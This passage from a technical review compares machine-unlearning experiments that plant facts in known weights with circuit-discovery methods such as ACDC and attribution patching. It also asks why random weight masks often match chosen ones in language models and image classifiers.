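Boglioni and colleagues did test recovery, and they planted facts under conditions closer to ordinary pretraining. They continued to pretrain OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of general text and text about 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate, random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded the input embeddings, normalization layers and last two transformer blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text could change every weight. Three groups supplied the forget set, so the facts to be forgotten were in 15% of the eligible weights.

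With masks that let only 1% or 2% of the weights change, neither model memorized the personal details well enough to be useful. With 5% masks both did, though less well than when every weight could change. This suggests that unrestricted training spreads such facts over more weights, or stores them in more suitable ones.

To measure how precisely an unlearning method targets the planted weights, Boglioni and colleagues score every weight by how it changed during unlearning. Some scores use the size of the change. Others measure whether the change reversed the one made during planting, or compare it with the change the same method makes in a model without planted facts. They then compute the AUC, which is the probability that a random weight from the forget-set masks scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each method, they use the type of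 score most favourable to it.

They tested MemFlex, SimNPO applied to the whole model, and AlphaEdit, which edits MLP matrices in layers that earlier causal tracing identified as important for facts. They also built an oracle, OracleGrad, which is given the forget-set masks and uses gradient difference to train only the weights in them. The table shows the results for email addresses. Exact memorization is the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicts correctly, so it should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

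| Model | Method | Exact memorization, forget | Exact memorization, retain | Change in MMLU (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| | MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| | SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| | OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| OLMo 3 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| | MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
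| | SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| | OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses and keep the others, but its weight changes identified the planted weights barely better than chance. OracleGrad's high AUC largely results from its design, because it could change only weights inside the masks. If 83% of the weights in the masks had changed and no others, the size of the changes alone would give an AUC of 0.915.

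The low AUCs of MemFlex and AlphaEdit may not carry over to facts that are concentrated in certain components. LACUNA scatters its planted weights at random, so outside the last two blocks every large component contains nearly the same share of them. A value vector with 4,096 entries would contain about 614 planted weights, with a standard deviation of only 23. No method that selects whole vectors or matrices can do much better than chance on such a target. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision inside the components that the two methods edit and found no improvement, but neither method was designed to distinguish between individual weights there.

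The even scatter of planted weights also makes it harder to explain why most selection methods beat random value vectors on LACUNA but not on Natural-TOFU. Hardly any vectors had unusually many planted weights, so the methods could not have been finding those. They might still have found vectors in which the planted weights mattered more.

Boglioni and colleagues also ran the recovery test described earlier. For email addresses, fewer profiles leaked after OracleGrad than after any other method, and many leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, although its changes barely targeted the planted weights. After MemFlex, which had an AUC of 0.500, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. These results show that resisting this attack did not require precise targeting.

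Email addresses are also easier to predict than licence numbers. After being trained on other people's addresses, a model might guess some of the forgotten ones from the person's name within its 200 attempts. Running the same attack on a model that had never learned these profiles would show how many leaks are guesses.

### The missing control in LACUNA

OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective, number of trainable weights and tuning, as well as in its location, and any of these could explain its better results. Boglioni and colleagues argue that OracleGrad shows the value of knowing the right location, but isolating that value would require running gradient difference on a random mask of the same size, which they did not do. They also did not run gradient difference on the whole model.

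On the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general abilities, by 28.8 points, while OracleGrad lowered it by 1.5. Freezing at least 85% of the weights might have prevented most of that damage regardless of which weights were left trainable. SimNPO's learning rate on this model was also twice OracleGrad's, and both ran for 200 epochs.

The six planted masks cover 30% of the eligible weights, which leaves 70% for a control. A random 15% from that remainder, tuned as carefully as the oracle, would be equivalent to the Random arm in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Training the retain-set masks would be a harsher comparison, since those weights hold the details the model should keep.

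Later work on LACUNA has not filled the gap. Qian and colleagues included random value vectors in their tests with NPO and SimNPO, but not in those with gradient difference. They also did not include the planted mask itself among the selections they compared.

### Accurate localization and the better place to intervene

Qian and colleagues injected invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through one of two sets of parameters, either the matrices that LoRA adds to a model or the model's own weights, which they call the backbone. They then tested whether a localization score could be used to identify which set held each fact, and in which set unlearning worked better.

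The localization score identified the storage site with an AUC of 0.981 and gave the right answer for 17 of 18 pairs of facts. The experimenters then unlearned 36 facts with NPO in each set of parameters, keeping the data, number of steps and number of trainable parameters (about 6 million) the same. They scored each result as forgetting minus damage to other abilities. Training the LoRA matrices gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts, by an average of 0.19 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.22). The storage site was the better place to unlearn for only 17 facts.

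The figure of 17 matches out of 36 follows almost entirely from LoRA's success. If the experimenters planted half the facts in each set of parameters, a set that always won would match the storage site 18 times. With 35 wins, the number of matches could only be 17 or 19. The experiment shows that one kind of parameter was easier to use for unlearning than the other, and that this difference outweighed any advantage of training where the fact was stored. It does not show that the storage site had no effect, because LoRA's lead might have been larger for facts stored in LoRA. Comparing its average lead for the two groups of facts would test that.

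The two sets differ in more than location. LoRA multiplies its matrices together and adds the product to the original weights, so training each set for the same number of steps can change the model's behaviour by different amounts. Lee and colleagues compared two regions of the same kind, so their test better isolates the effect of location.

Qian and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that a team should choose weights by the expected effect of changing them, and they designed the Intervention Score for this purpose. It comes from the same kind of expansion as gradient saliency. Let $u$ be the direction of the first unlearning step, so that the parameters move by $-\eta u$, and let $u_g$ be the part of it that falls in a group of weights $g$. If only that group moves, a test loss $\ell_q$ changes by

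$$\ell_q(\theta_0-\eta u_g)-\ell_q(\theta_0)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla_g\ell_q,\;u_g\rangle$$

where $\nabla_g\ell_q$ is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights in the group. The score combines four such effects, as described earlier. If the test loss were simply the unlearning loss, the inner product would be the sum of the squared gradients in the group, and the method would select the weights with the largest gradients.

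Unlike a storage location, the score depends on the objective. On Natural-TOFU, the masks it selected for NPO and SimNPO shared only a quarter of their vectors (a Jaccard index of about 0.143). Some of that disagreement could be noise in the ranking. If most of it is real, no single mask can be best for both objectives, even one that contains every weight that stores the facts.

The expansion describes only a very small first step, so the ranking may be wrong by the end of training. Qian and colleagues did not report which location the Intervention Score ranked higher in their planting experiment, so whether the score can predict the better of two known locations remains untested in that experiment.

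### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when deletion and training are considered separately. In deletion, as in skill grafting, the rest of the network cannot adapt, so the location matters a great deal. On DEL, for example, switching off the neurons Hard Concrete selected removed far more of the target text than switching off random neurons did.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. To plant biology knowledge in a known location, they allowed articles labelled as biology to change only certain attention heads and MLP neurons. They switched those parts off on some of the other articles so that the rest of the model learned to work without them, which should reduce the dependence that Ghosal and colleagues observed. After training, they deleted the reserved weights by setting them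 to zero.

After the planted location was deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match the performance of an ordinary model. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same amount, while a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed 13 million. The deletion and RMU differ in both location and type of intervention, however, so this comparison cannot show how well RMU would have worked in the same reserved weights.

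| Study | Planted location | Intervention | Outcome measured | Result for the planted location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 10% of value vectors | Training with four objectives | Forgetting and retention | No detectable advantage over a random region |
| Boglioni and colleagues | 15% of eligible single weights | Training with gradient difference | Forgetting, retention and recovery | Strong, but without a random region for comparison |
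| Qian and colleagues | LoRA matrices or the model's own weights | Training with NPO | Forgetting minus damage | LoRA worked better wherever the facts were |
| Shilov and colleagues | Reserved attention heads and MLP neurons | Deletion | Forgetting, retention and recovery | Slow recovery after deletion |

The other important difference between the studies is the outcome they measured. The two that found no benefit from unlearning at the storage site measured only the models' answers immediately after unlearning. The two with encouraging results for the planted location also tried to restore the knowledge, but neither compared the planted location with a random location of the same size under the same intervention.

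Adding a recovery test to the experiment by Lee and colleagues would settle much of this. A researcher would unlearn facts in the planted region of one model and the random region of another, to the same level of forgetting, then briefly retrain both models on a few of the forgotten facts and measure how many of the others return. If more return after unlearning in the random region, where the planted vectors are still intact, then knowing the storage location protects against recovery even though it does not improve the initial trade-off. If the same number return, OracleGrad's advantage on email addresses probably came from something other than its location.

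## Results in circuit discovery

Finding a circuit resembles pruning more than unlearning does. A researcher ranks a network's components, or the connections between them, keeps the highest-ranked and ablates the rest. The network is not trained afterwards, so it cannot adapt to a poor choice. Researchers judge a circuit mainly by its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour on a task it reproduces. They have used scores from pruning both as baselines for new search methods and as parts of new methods.

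Most of the studies below treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Each node adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later nodes read, so an edge runs from each node to every later one. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, has about 32,000 such edges. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass to measure the effect of each edge, which is impractical for larger models.

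### Attribution patching and SNIP

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Let $a$ be an activation in the clean run, $a'$ its value in the corrupted run, and $M$ the measure of the behaviour. The Taylor expansion behind the pruning scores, cut off after the first-order term, gives

$$M(a)-M(a')\approx(a-a')\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken in the clean run. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for the whole network. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input, so it covers only the effect that passes directly from $u$ to $v$. This version is called edge attribution patching, or EAP.

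SNIP makes the same kind of estimate for a weight, with zero as the replacement value. The two are even closer than they look. On token $t$, a weight $w$ multiplies an input $x_t$ and contributes $wx_t$ to one of the layer's outputs. Let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ at that output. Applying attribution patching to this contribution, with zero in place of the corrupted value, and adding over tokens gives

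$$\sum_t (wx_t)\,\delta_t = w\sum_t x_t\delta_t = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The absolute value of the right-hand side is the SNIP score. SNIP is therefore attribution patching applied to single weights, with zero ablation.

The replacement value can change the ranking. Suppose one component has an activation of 10 on a prompt about France and 9 on the matching prompt about Italy, with a gradient of 2. Another has activations of 3 and −1 and a gradient of 1. Replacing each France activation with the Italy activation gives scores of 2 and 4, while replacing it with zero gives 20 and 3. The first component is like the nearly constant unit that Mozer and Smolensky described, because the network relies on it but its activation barely differs between the two prompts.

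Attribution patching fails when the metric is at a minimum, because the gradient there is zero and so every edge scores zero. This happens with a common metric, the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree, as they do when the model is unmodified. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by using metrics such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. SNIP has the same weakness on a model that fits its data perfectly.

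A related problem arises when the metric levels off. Suppose $M$ rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Patching lowers $M$ by 1, but the gradient in the clean run is zero, so the score is also zero. Integrated gradients, the method that Chang and colleagues used to find memorized text, averages the gradient along the path between the two values. Here the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

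*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adding integrated gradients to EAP. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations from corrupted to clean values, one layer at a time. EAP-IG-inputs moves only the input token embeddings and lets the network compute everything else, which takes far fewer passes. Both usually use five steps.

### Early comparisons

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) used pruning scores to find the part of an image classifier that computes a single feature. They replaced the loss in each score with the feature's activation and ranked convolutional kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one feature map to another. They tested SNIP, ActGrad, which multiplies an activation by its gradient, and FORCE, which applies SNIP repeatedly, pruning a little each time. The controls were magnitude and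 a random ranking.

The experiment covered 60 features in each of five networks, with scores computed on 2,000 images. For each feature, between 99% and 0.1% of the connected kernels were kept, without retraining, and the feature's activations in the pruned network were correlated with its original ones. The three gradient scores preserved the features about equally well, with ActGrad slightly better in places, and all three did better than magnitude and random selection. Magnitude did worse than the gradient scores even in a network whose training had pushed unimportant weights towards zero, which should have favoured it.

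A likely reason is that the gradient scores, unlike magnitude, are specific to the feature. The tie between SNIP and FORCE is more surprising, because FORCE recomputes importance as the network shrinks and so should account for interactions that a single ranking misses.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) brought pruning methods into language-model circuit discovery as baselines for its algorithm, ACDC. ACDC works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces the signal on one incoming edge at a time with its corrupted value and measures how much further the circuit's predictions move from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge before testing the next one, so each decision depends on the edges already removed.

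The first comparison method was the head importance score, which Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed in 2019 for pruning attention heads. It averages the absolute value of a head's output times its gradient. Conmy and colleagues extended the score to other components and replaced zeros with corrupted activations. They note that the result is attribution patching with an absolute value added. The second method was subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to preserve the model's behaviour while selecting few components.

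The experiments tested how well each method recovered circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom threw a ball to" with "Anna". In Greater-Than, it completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and in Docstring, it predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function. The table gives the AUC for identifying the circuit's edges, where 0.5 is chance. "Task measure" means a task-specific measure such as a logit difference.

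| Task | Metric and replacement | ACDC | Head importance | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL, corrupted | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| IOI | Task measure, corrupted | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| IOI | KL, zero | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |
| Greater-Than | KL, corrupted | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| Greater-Than | Task measure, corrupted | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| Greater-Than | KL, zero | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.163 |
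| Docstring | KL, corrupted | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Docstring | Task measure, corrupted | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
| Docstring | KL, zero | 0.906 | 0.805 | 0.428 |

ACDC did best on all three tasks with KL divergence and corrupted activations, the setting that Conmy and colleagues prefer. With the task measure, each method did best on one task. By their formula, the head importance score should be zero everywhere under KL divergence, so its results with that metric are hard to interpret. A fairer comparison uses the better of the two metrics for each method, with corrupted activations. ACDC still leads on all three tasks, but on IOI it beats the head importance score by only 0.033.

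The result also depended on whether Conmy and colleagues scored the recovery of edges or nodes. The head importance score ranks nodes, so it cannot keep one of a node's edges and drop another. It led on IOI when they scored edges with the task measure, but when they scored nodes with the same measure, its AUC was 0.728, below 0.777 for ACDC and 0.797 for subnetwork probing.

Hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard because they may include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. Conmy and colleagues therefore added two tiny transformers compiled from programs to their tests, so they knew the exact circuits. ACDC recovered both perfectly with zero ablation. With corrupted activations, its AUC was 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other. They also ran the methods on networks with shuffled weights, which should contain no circuit for the task. With zero ablation, the head importance score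 and subnetwork probing could still find subgraphs that improved the metric, which suggests that these two methods are somewhat more likely to return circuits that do not exist.

Later that year, Syed and colleagues ranked edges by absolute EAP score and kept the highest-scoring ones. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the same three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. EAP's advantage in compute was much larger, since it needs two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of the number of edges, while ACDC tests edges one by one.

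EAP succeeded without approximating activation patching accurately. On Docstring, the estimated and measured effects of the edges were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP greatly overestimated some of the largest effects. Such errors do little harm to a ranking as long as the circuit's edges stay near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP's gradient scores to filter the edges quickly, then running the slower ACDC search on those that remain. They found that this worked better than EAP alone.

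### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Comparisons of this kind used different tasks, metrics and circuit sizes, so in 2025 Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to standardize them. Its circuit track covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. Every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from a matched counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

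$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated.

The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that methods aren't judged at one arbitrary size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line $f=1$, so 0 is best. CPR rewards finding the components that help the model give the right answer, while CMD rewards matching the full model, including any components that hurt its performance. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues therefore keep the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD, those with the largest absolute scores.

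A random ordering of the edges already earns a CPR of about 0.25. The two largest circuits on the grid contain 50% and 100% of the edges. With a random half of the edges, faithfulness is still close to 0. With all the edges, it is 1 by definition, because the circuit is the whole model. Joining these two points with a straight line adds a triangle with an area of

$$\tfrac12\times(1-0.5)\times(0+1)=0.25$$

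The random ordering's CMD is about 0.75 for the same reason. Scores should therefore be compared with 0.25 and 0.75, not with 0 and 1.

The table gives results on the public test set for the three task-model combinations on which Mueller and colleagues could run every listed method. Exact patching measures each edge's effect separately instead of estimating it. The learned mask comes from uniform gradient sampling, which trains a mask over the edges.

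| Method | IOI, GPT-2: CPR / CMD | IOI, Qwen 2.5: CPR / CMD | Colours, Qwen 2.5: CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching, which EAP is meant to approximate, was clearly best only on IOI with GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain why it didn't do better. It also measures each edge on its own, so it misses interactions, as Zero-Out did in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.

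The benchmark also includes a planted-location test for edges, using a small model trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. EAP identified the circuit's edges with an AUC of 0.73, EAP-IG-inputs with 0.71 and EAP-IG-activations with 0.81. Random scores reached 0.44 and exact patching only 0.28. EAP-IG-activations outperformed EAP-IG-inputs on this model, the reverse of their average ranking on the others.

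The benchmark's random control is easy to beat because it is not layer-matched. The benchmark also includes no ranking by weight magnitude or Fisher score. The harder baselines to beat are EAP and EAP-IG, which belong to the same family as SNIP, so a new method for finding circuits has to outperform a score descended from pruning scores.

The benchmark became a shared task that same year, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Three teams entered circuit-localization methods, and two of them started from existing attribution scores. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask initialized with EAP-IG scores. On the hidden test set for IOI with GPT-2, this ensemble reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.89 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.39 for exact patching.

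The second team computed EAP-IG scores on repeated resamples of the data and discarded edges whose score kept changing sign. It also chose a fixed proportion of edges for their positive effect and the rest by absolute value. These changes raised CPR on IOI with Llama 3.1 from 2.04 to 2.39, but CMD on the colour questions with the same model was 0.45, far worse than with EAP-IG-inputs. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its method reached a CPR of 2.24 on IOI with GPT-2, but only 0.35 with Qwen 2.5.

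### A learned ranking

By September 2026, a method that learns its ranking led the benchmark by a wide margin. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report an average CPR of 5.6 on the hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method led on every combination of model and task, with improvements of 45.9% to 343.0%.

The method gives each component a trainable score $s_i$. At every training step it draws a random budget $k$ and converts the scores into a soft mask

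$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the mask values add up to $k$. A component with a mask value of 0.7 passes on 70% of its own activation and 30% of the counterfactual one. Gradient descent then changes the scores so that the masked model prefers the original answer. Because the budget varies from step to step, one set of scores has to work at every circuit size. Earlier mask-learning methods usually train a separate mask for each size.

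The method also has a close connection to attribution patching. Before training, all scores are zero and all mask values are equal. Let $q_i$ be the component's current activation minus its counterfactual one, multiplied by the gradient of the loss at that component. The first gradient with respect to $s_i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i}=\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(q_i-\bar q)$$

where $\alpha$ is the shared mask value and $\bar q$ is the average of all the $q_i$. Subtracting the average does not change the order, so the first training step ranks components by an attribution-patching score, computed in a partly ablated model. Averaged over budgets, that step gives a version of integrated gradients. The rest of the training can correct this ranking for interactions between components, which no single gradient captures.

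Arora and colleagues tuned and reran the main baselines on the public test set. Their method beat all of them at both node and edge level, and the differences were statistically significant. However, their method has an advantage because it trains on the logit difference that the benchmark then measures, whereas EAP only estimates how single components affect that difference. The learned masks in the grafting experiments by Panigrahi and colleagues have a similar advantage.

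The CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits preferred the right answer several times more strongly than the full model did. A circuit can do this by including components that favour the answer and leaving out those that oppose it. CMD penalizes this because it measures the area between the curve of $f$ and the line $f=1$. That area is at least as large as the difference between their average heights, so these circuits must have an average CMD of at least about 4.6, compared with 0.75 for a random ordering. A ranking meant to match the full model would need a different training objective.

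Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can offset values below 1 at others. Large circuits also dominate the score, because the ten circuit sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale but the area is computed on a linear one. For example, a method that reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 0.1% of the edges and stays there has a CPR of 0.999, while a method with a faithfulness of 0 up to 5% of the edges and 1 from 10% onwards still scores 0.925.

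They therefore added a measure called compactness, which is how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The learned ranking had the highest CPR for every kind of component they tested, but its compactness was sometimes slightly lower than that of integrated gradients. Drawing small budgets more often during training put it ahead on compactness but lowered its CPR somewhat. Two older mask-learning methods, each trained at a single size, scored well on CPR but had lower compactness than the plain product of activation difference and gradient.

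### Why rankings of methods reverse

Circuit size is one reason. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models on a copying task in which a sequence of words begins to repeat and the model must supply the next word. When they matched EAP-IG circuits to ACDC's in size, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. The ACDC circuits they used to choose its settings contained 2.6–9.4% of these models' edges.

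EAP-IG scores each edge independently, so its top edges may not form a connected path from input to output. An edge carries nothing useful if the circuit has cut off the signal that should reach it. This problem is more likely in small circuits, since a large circuit probably contains the missing links anyway. ACDC is less likely to leave out these links because it checks the remaining circuit after every removal. Mueller and colleagues describe a simple way to avoid the problem with attribution scores by building the circuit outwards from the output and adding only edges that connect to it. Testing EAP-IG with this procedure would show how much of the gap comes from its scores and how much from how the circuit is assembled.

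The comparison also favours ACDC because Makou and colleagues chose its thresholds to make its circuits small and accurate, then tested EAP-IG at the resulting sizes. Their result is strong evidence that EAP-IG does badly at those sizes on this task, but a comparison over many sizes might be less one-sided. The result does not contradict the benchmark, which gives small circuits little weight, measures only whether the model prefers one answer to another, and has no baseline results for ACDC. ACDC was also slow, taking up to 3.5 hours for one circuit.

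The size of a circuit depends on which edges the experimenter counts. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any node where a selected edge starts, including many that the method did not select. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A method can therefore look faithful at a small budget because the circuit being tested has more edges than the budget allows.

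The choice of metric also affects rankings. On IOI with Qwen 2.5, EAP's CPR of 0.26 was slightly below that of a random ordering, yet its CMD of 0.15 was far better than random. EAP had found edges with large effects, but those with the highest positive scores did not form a circuit that favoured the right answer. For CMD, edges are ranked by absolute value, which also keeps those with large negative estimated effects. Some of these may actually work against the right answer, and others may have the wrong sign because the approximation is poor.

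The type of ablation matters because it determines which inputs the circuit's components receive. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the type of ablation affects circuit evaluation. They swapped some components of known circuits for four tasks to create many alternative circuits of equal size. They then compared pairs of circuits to check whether the one with the better faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, also reproduced the model's behaviour better on new prompts. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts. In the first column, the ablated edges carried activations from other prompts.

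| Task | Other prompts | Mean activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym (predicting its letters) | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

With zero ablation on Greater-Than, selecting by score picked out the worse circuit more often than the better one, and when it did, that circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the new prompts. However, Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour on new prompts by ablating with activations from other prompts, which gives that type of ablation an advantage in the table. The error rates in the first column are more informative because the score and the test used the same kind of ablation there and still ranked circuits differently.

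The disagreement was more common among circuits that real search methods had found. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits from the same method, using EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of subnetwork probing. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when ablation used activations from other prompts. They attribute part of this to the unusual inputs that ablation creates, which suit some circuits better than others. Restoring some of the intact model's signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. A small difference in faithfulness between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one of them found the better circuit. Evaluating the finished circuits again with a second type of ablation would show whether the ranking of the methods holds, and it takes little extra work because it requires no new search.

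## Why cheap scores and random subsets are hard to beat

When a team trains the weights it selected, random masks and simple scores often do about as well as a localization method. Even the region where Lee and colleagues planted the facts gave no detectable advantage. When a team instead deletes weights or ablates components, random selections usually do far worse than chosen ones. A good explanation has to account for both results.

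There are four main possible explanations. The loss gradient may determine where a model changes, regardless of the mask. Importance scores may mostly measure general importance. The number of weights taken from each layer may matter more than which weights they are. And a large network may contain many subsets, any of which can produce the same change. Several of these explanations may be true, but they lead to different predictions.

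### The gradient decides where the model changes

Habbati and colleagues made the image classifier ResNet-18 forget one class at a time and varied only the mask, which determines which weights are trained. They used ten classes each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three seeds per class. Every arm trained for ten epochs, with random relabelling on the forgotten class and the ordinary loss on the other classes. One arm used SalUn's mask, which selects the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. The other arms trained a random half, the half with the highest Fisher scores, all the weights, or only early layers (described below).

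The table shows prototype recovery, the percentage of forgotten-class images still recognizable from the model's internal features.

| Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients (SalUn) | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random half | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| Highest Fisher scores | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| All weights | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Early layers only | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| *Original model* | 94.3 | 67.9 |
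| *Retrained without the class* | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| *Untrained network* | 25.5 | 22.4 |

The SalUn, random and unmasked models all stopped predicting the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, the SalUn, random, Fisher and unmasked arms were equivalent within 5 percentage points. But they all stayed close to the original model's 94.3%, so random relabelling barely changed this measure under any mask. The tie shows that a better choice of weights did not fix the objective. It is weaker evidence about objectives that do remove the class from the features.

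On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery varied too much between classes to show whether the SalUn and random masks were equivalent. The linear-classifier test varied less, and there the SalUn, random and unmasked arms were equivalent.

Habbati and colleagues attribute the ties to gradient concentration. Before any masking, the last two of ResNet-18's four stages and its final classifier contained about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. In their account, every mask therefore acts on an update that is already concentrated in the same late layers.

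However, the late layers also contain most of the weights. The last stage supplied 71.5% of the weights in the SalUn mask on CIFAR-10, and the mask took 47.6% of that stage. Since the mask contains half of the network, the stage must hold

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.715}{0.476}\approx 75\%$$

of all the weights. The same calculation for the last two stages and the classifier together gives about 94%. A gradient spread evenly over the weights would therefore have put 94% of its energy there, slightly more than the 92% observed. The last stage and the classifier alone have about 83% of the energy and 75% of the weights, which is only a mild concentration.

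The tie between masks doesn't depend on the gradient being concentrated in particular layers. A random half of the weights contains, on average, half of each layer's squared gradient, so a random mask preserves the gradient's distribution over layers, whatever it is. If the late layers have 92 units of squared gradient and the early layers have 8, the random mask leaves about 46 and 4.

To test whether the late layers are necessary, the early-layer arm trained only the first layer and the first three stages, about a quarter of the weights, and froze the rest. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4%. Changing early weights alters the inputs to the late layers, so the model's answers can change while the late weights stay fixed. A mask can therefore make the model stop giving an answer without covering the layers where the gradient is usually concentrated.

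Location did affect prototype recovery on CIFAR-100, which was 59.0% with the early-layer mask and 25.5% with SalUn's. Tripling the learning rate for the early-layer mask gave 59.4%, so slow training probably doesn't explain the difference. The early-layer mask was half the size of the others, so a random quarter of the whole network would have been a closer control. A linear classifier still recognized the class in 92.2% of cases after early-layer training and 92.5% after SalUn, compared with 87.4% after retraining, so neither location erased the class.

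Habbati and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, each forgotten class ended up with the same wrong label under the SalUn mask, the random mask and no mask. In all ten cases, that label was the next one in the dataset's standard order, so airplanes became automobiles, and trucks, the last class, became airplanes. The researchers attribute the agreement to the geometry of the features, but similarity between classes would hardly produce this pattern, and neither would randomly drawn labels. The relabelling itself seems to have assigned each class the next label. If so, the agreement comes from the training objective, which was the same in every arm.

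### Scores measure general importance

If a gradient score mostly measured general importance, it would select nearly the same weights for every target, as magnitude does. Habbati and colleagues tested this by comparing SalUn masks for different classes. Two random masks that each contain half of the weights have an expected Jaccard index of $J_0 = 1/3$. On CIFAR-10, masks for different classes had an average index of 0.397. The study's "specificity index" expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

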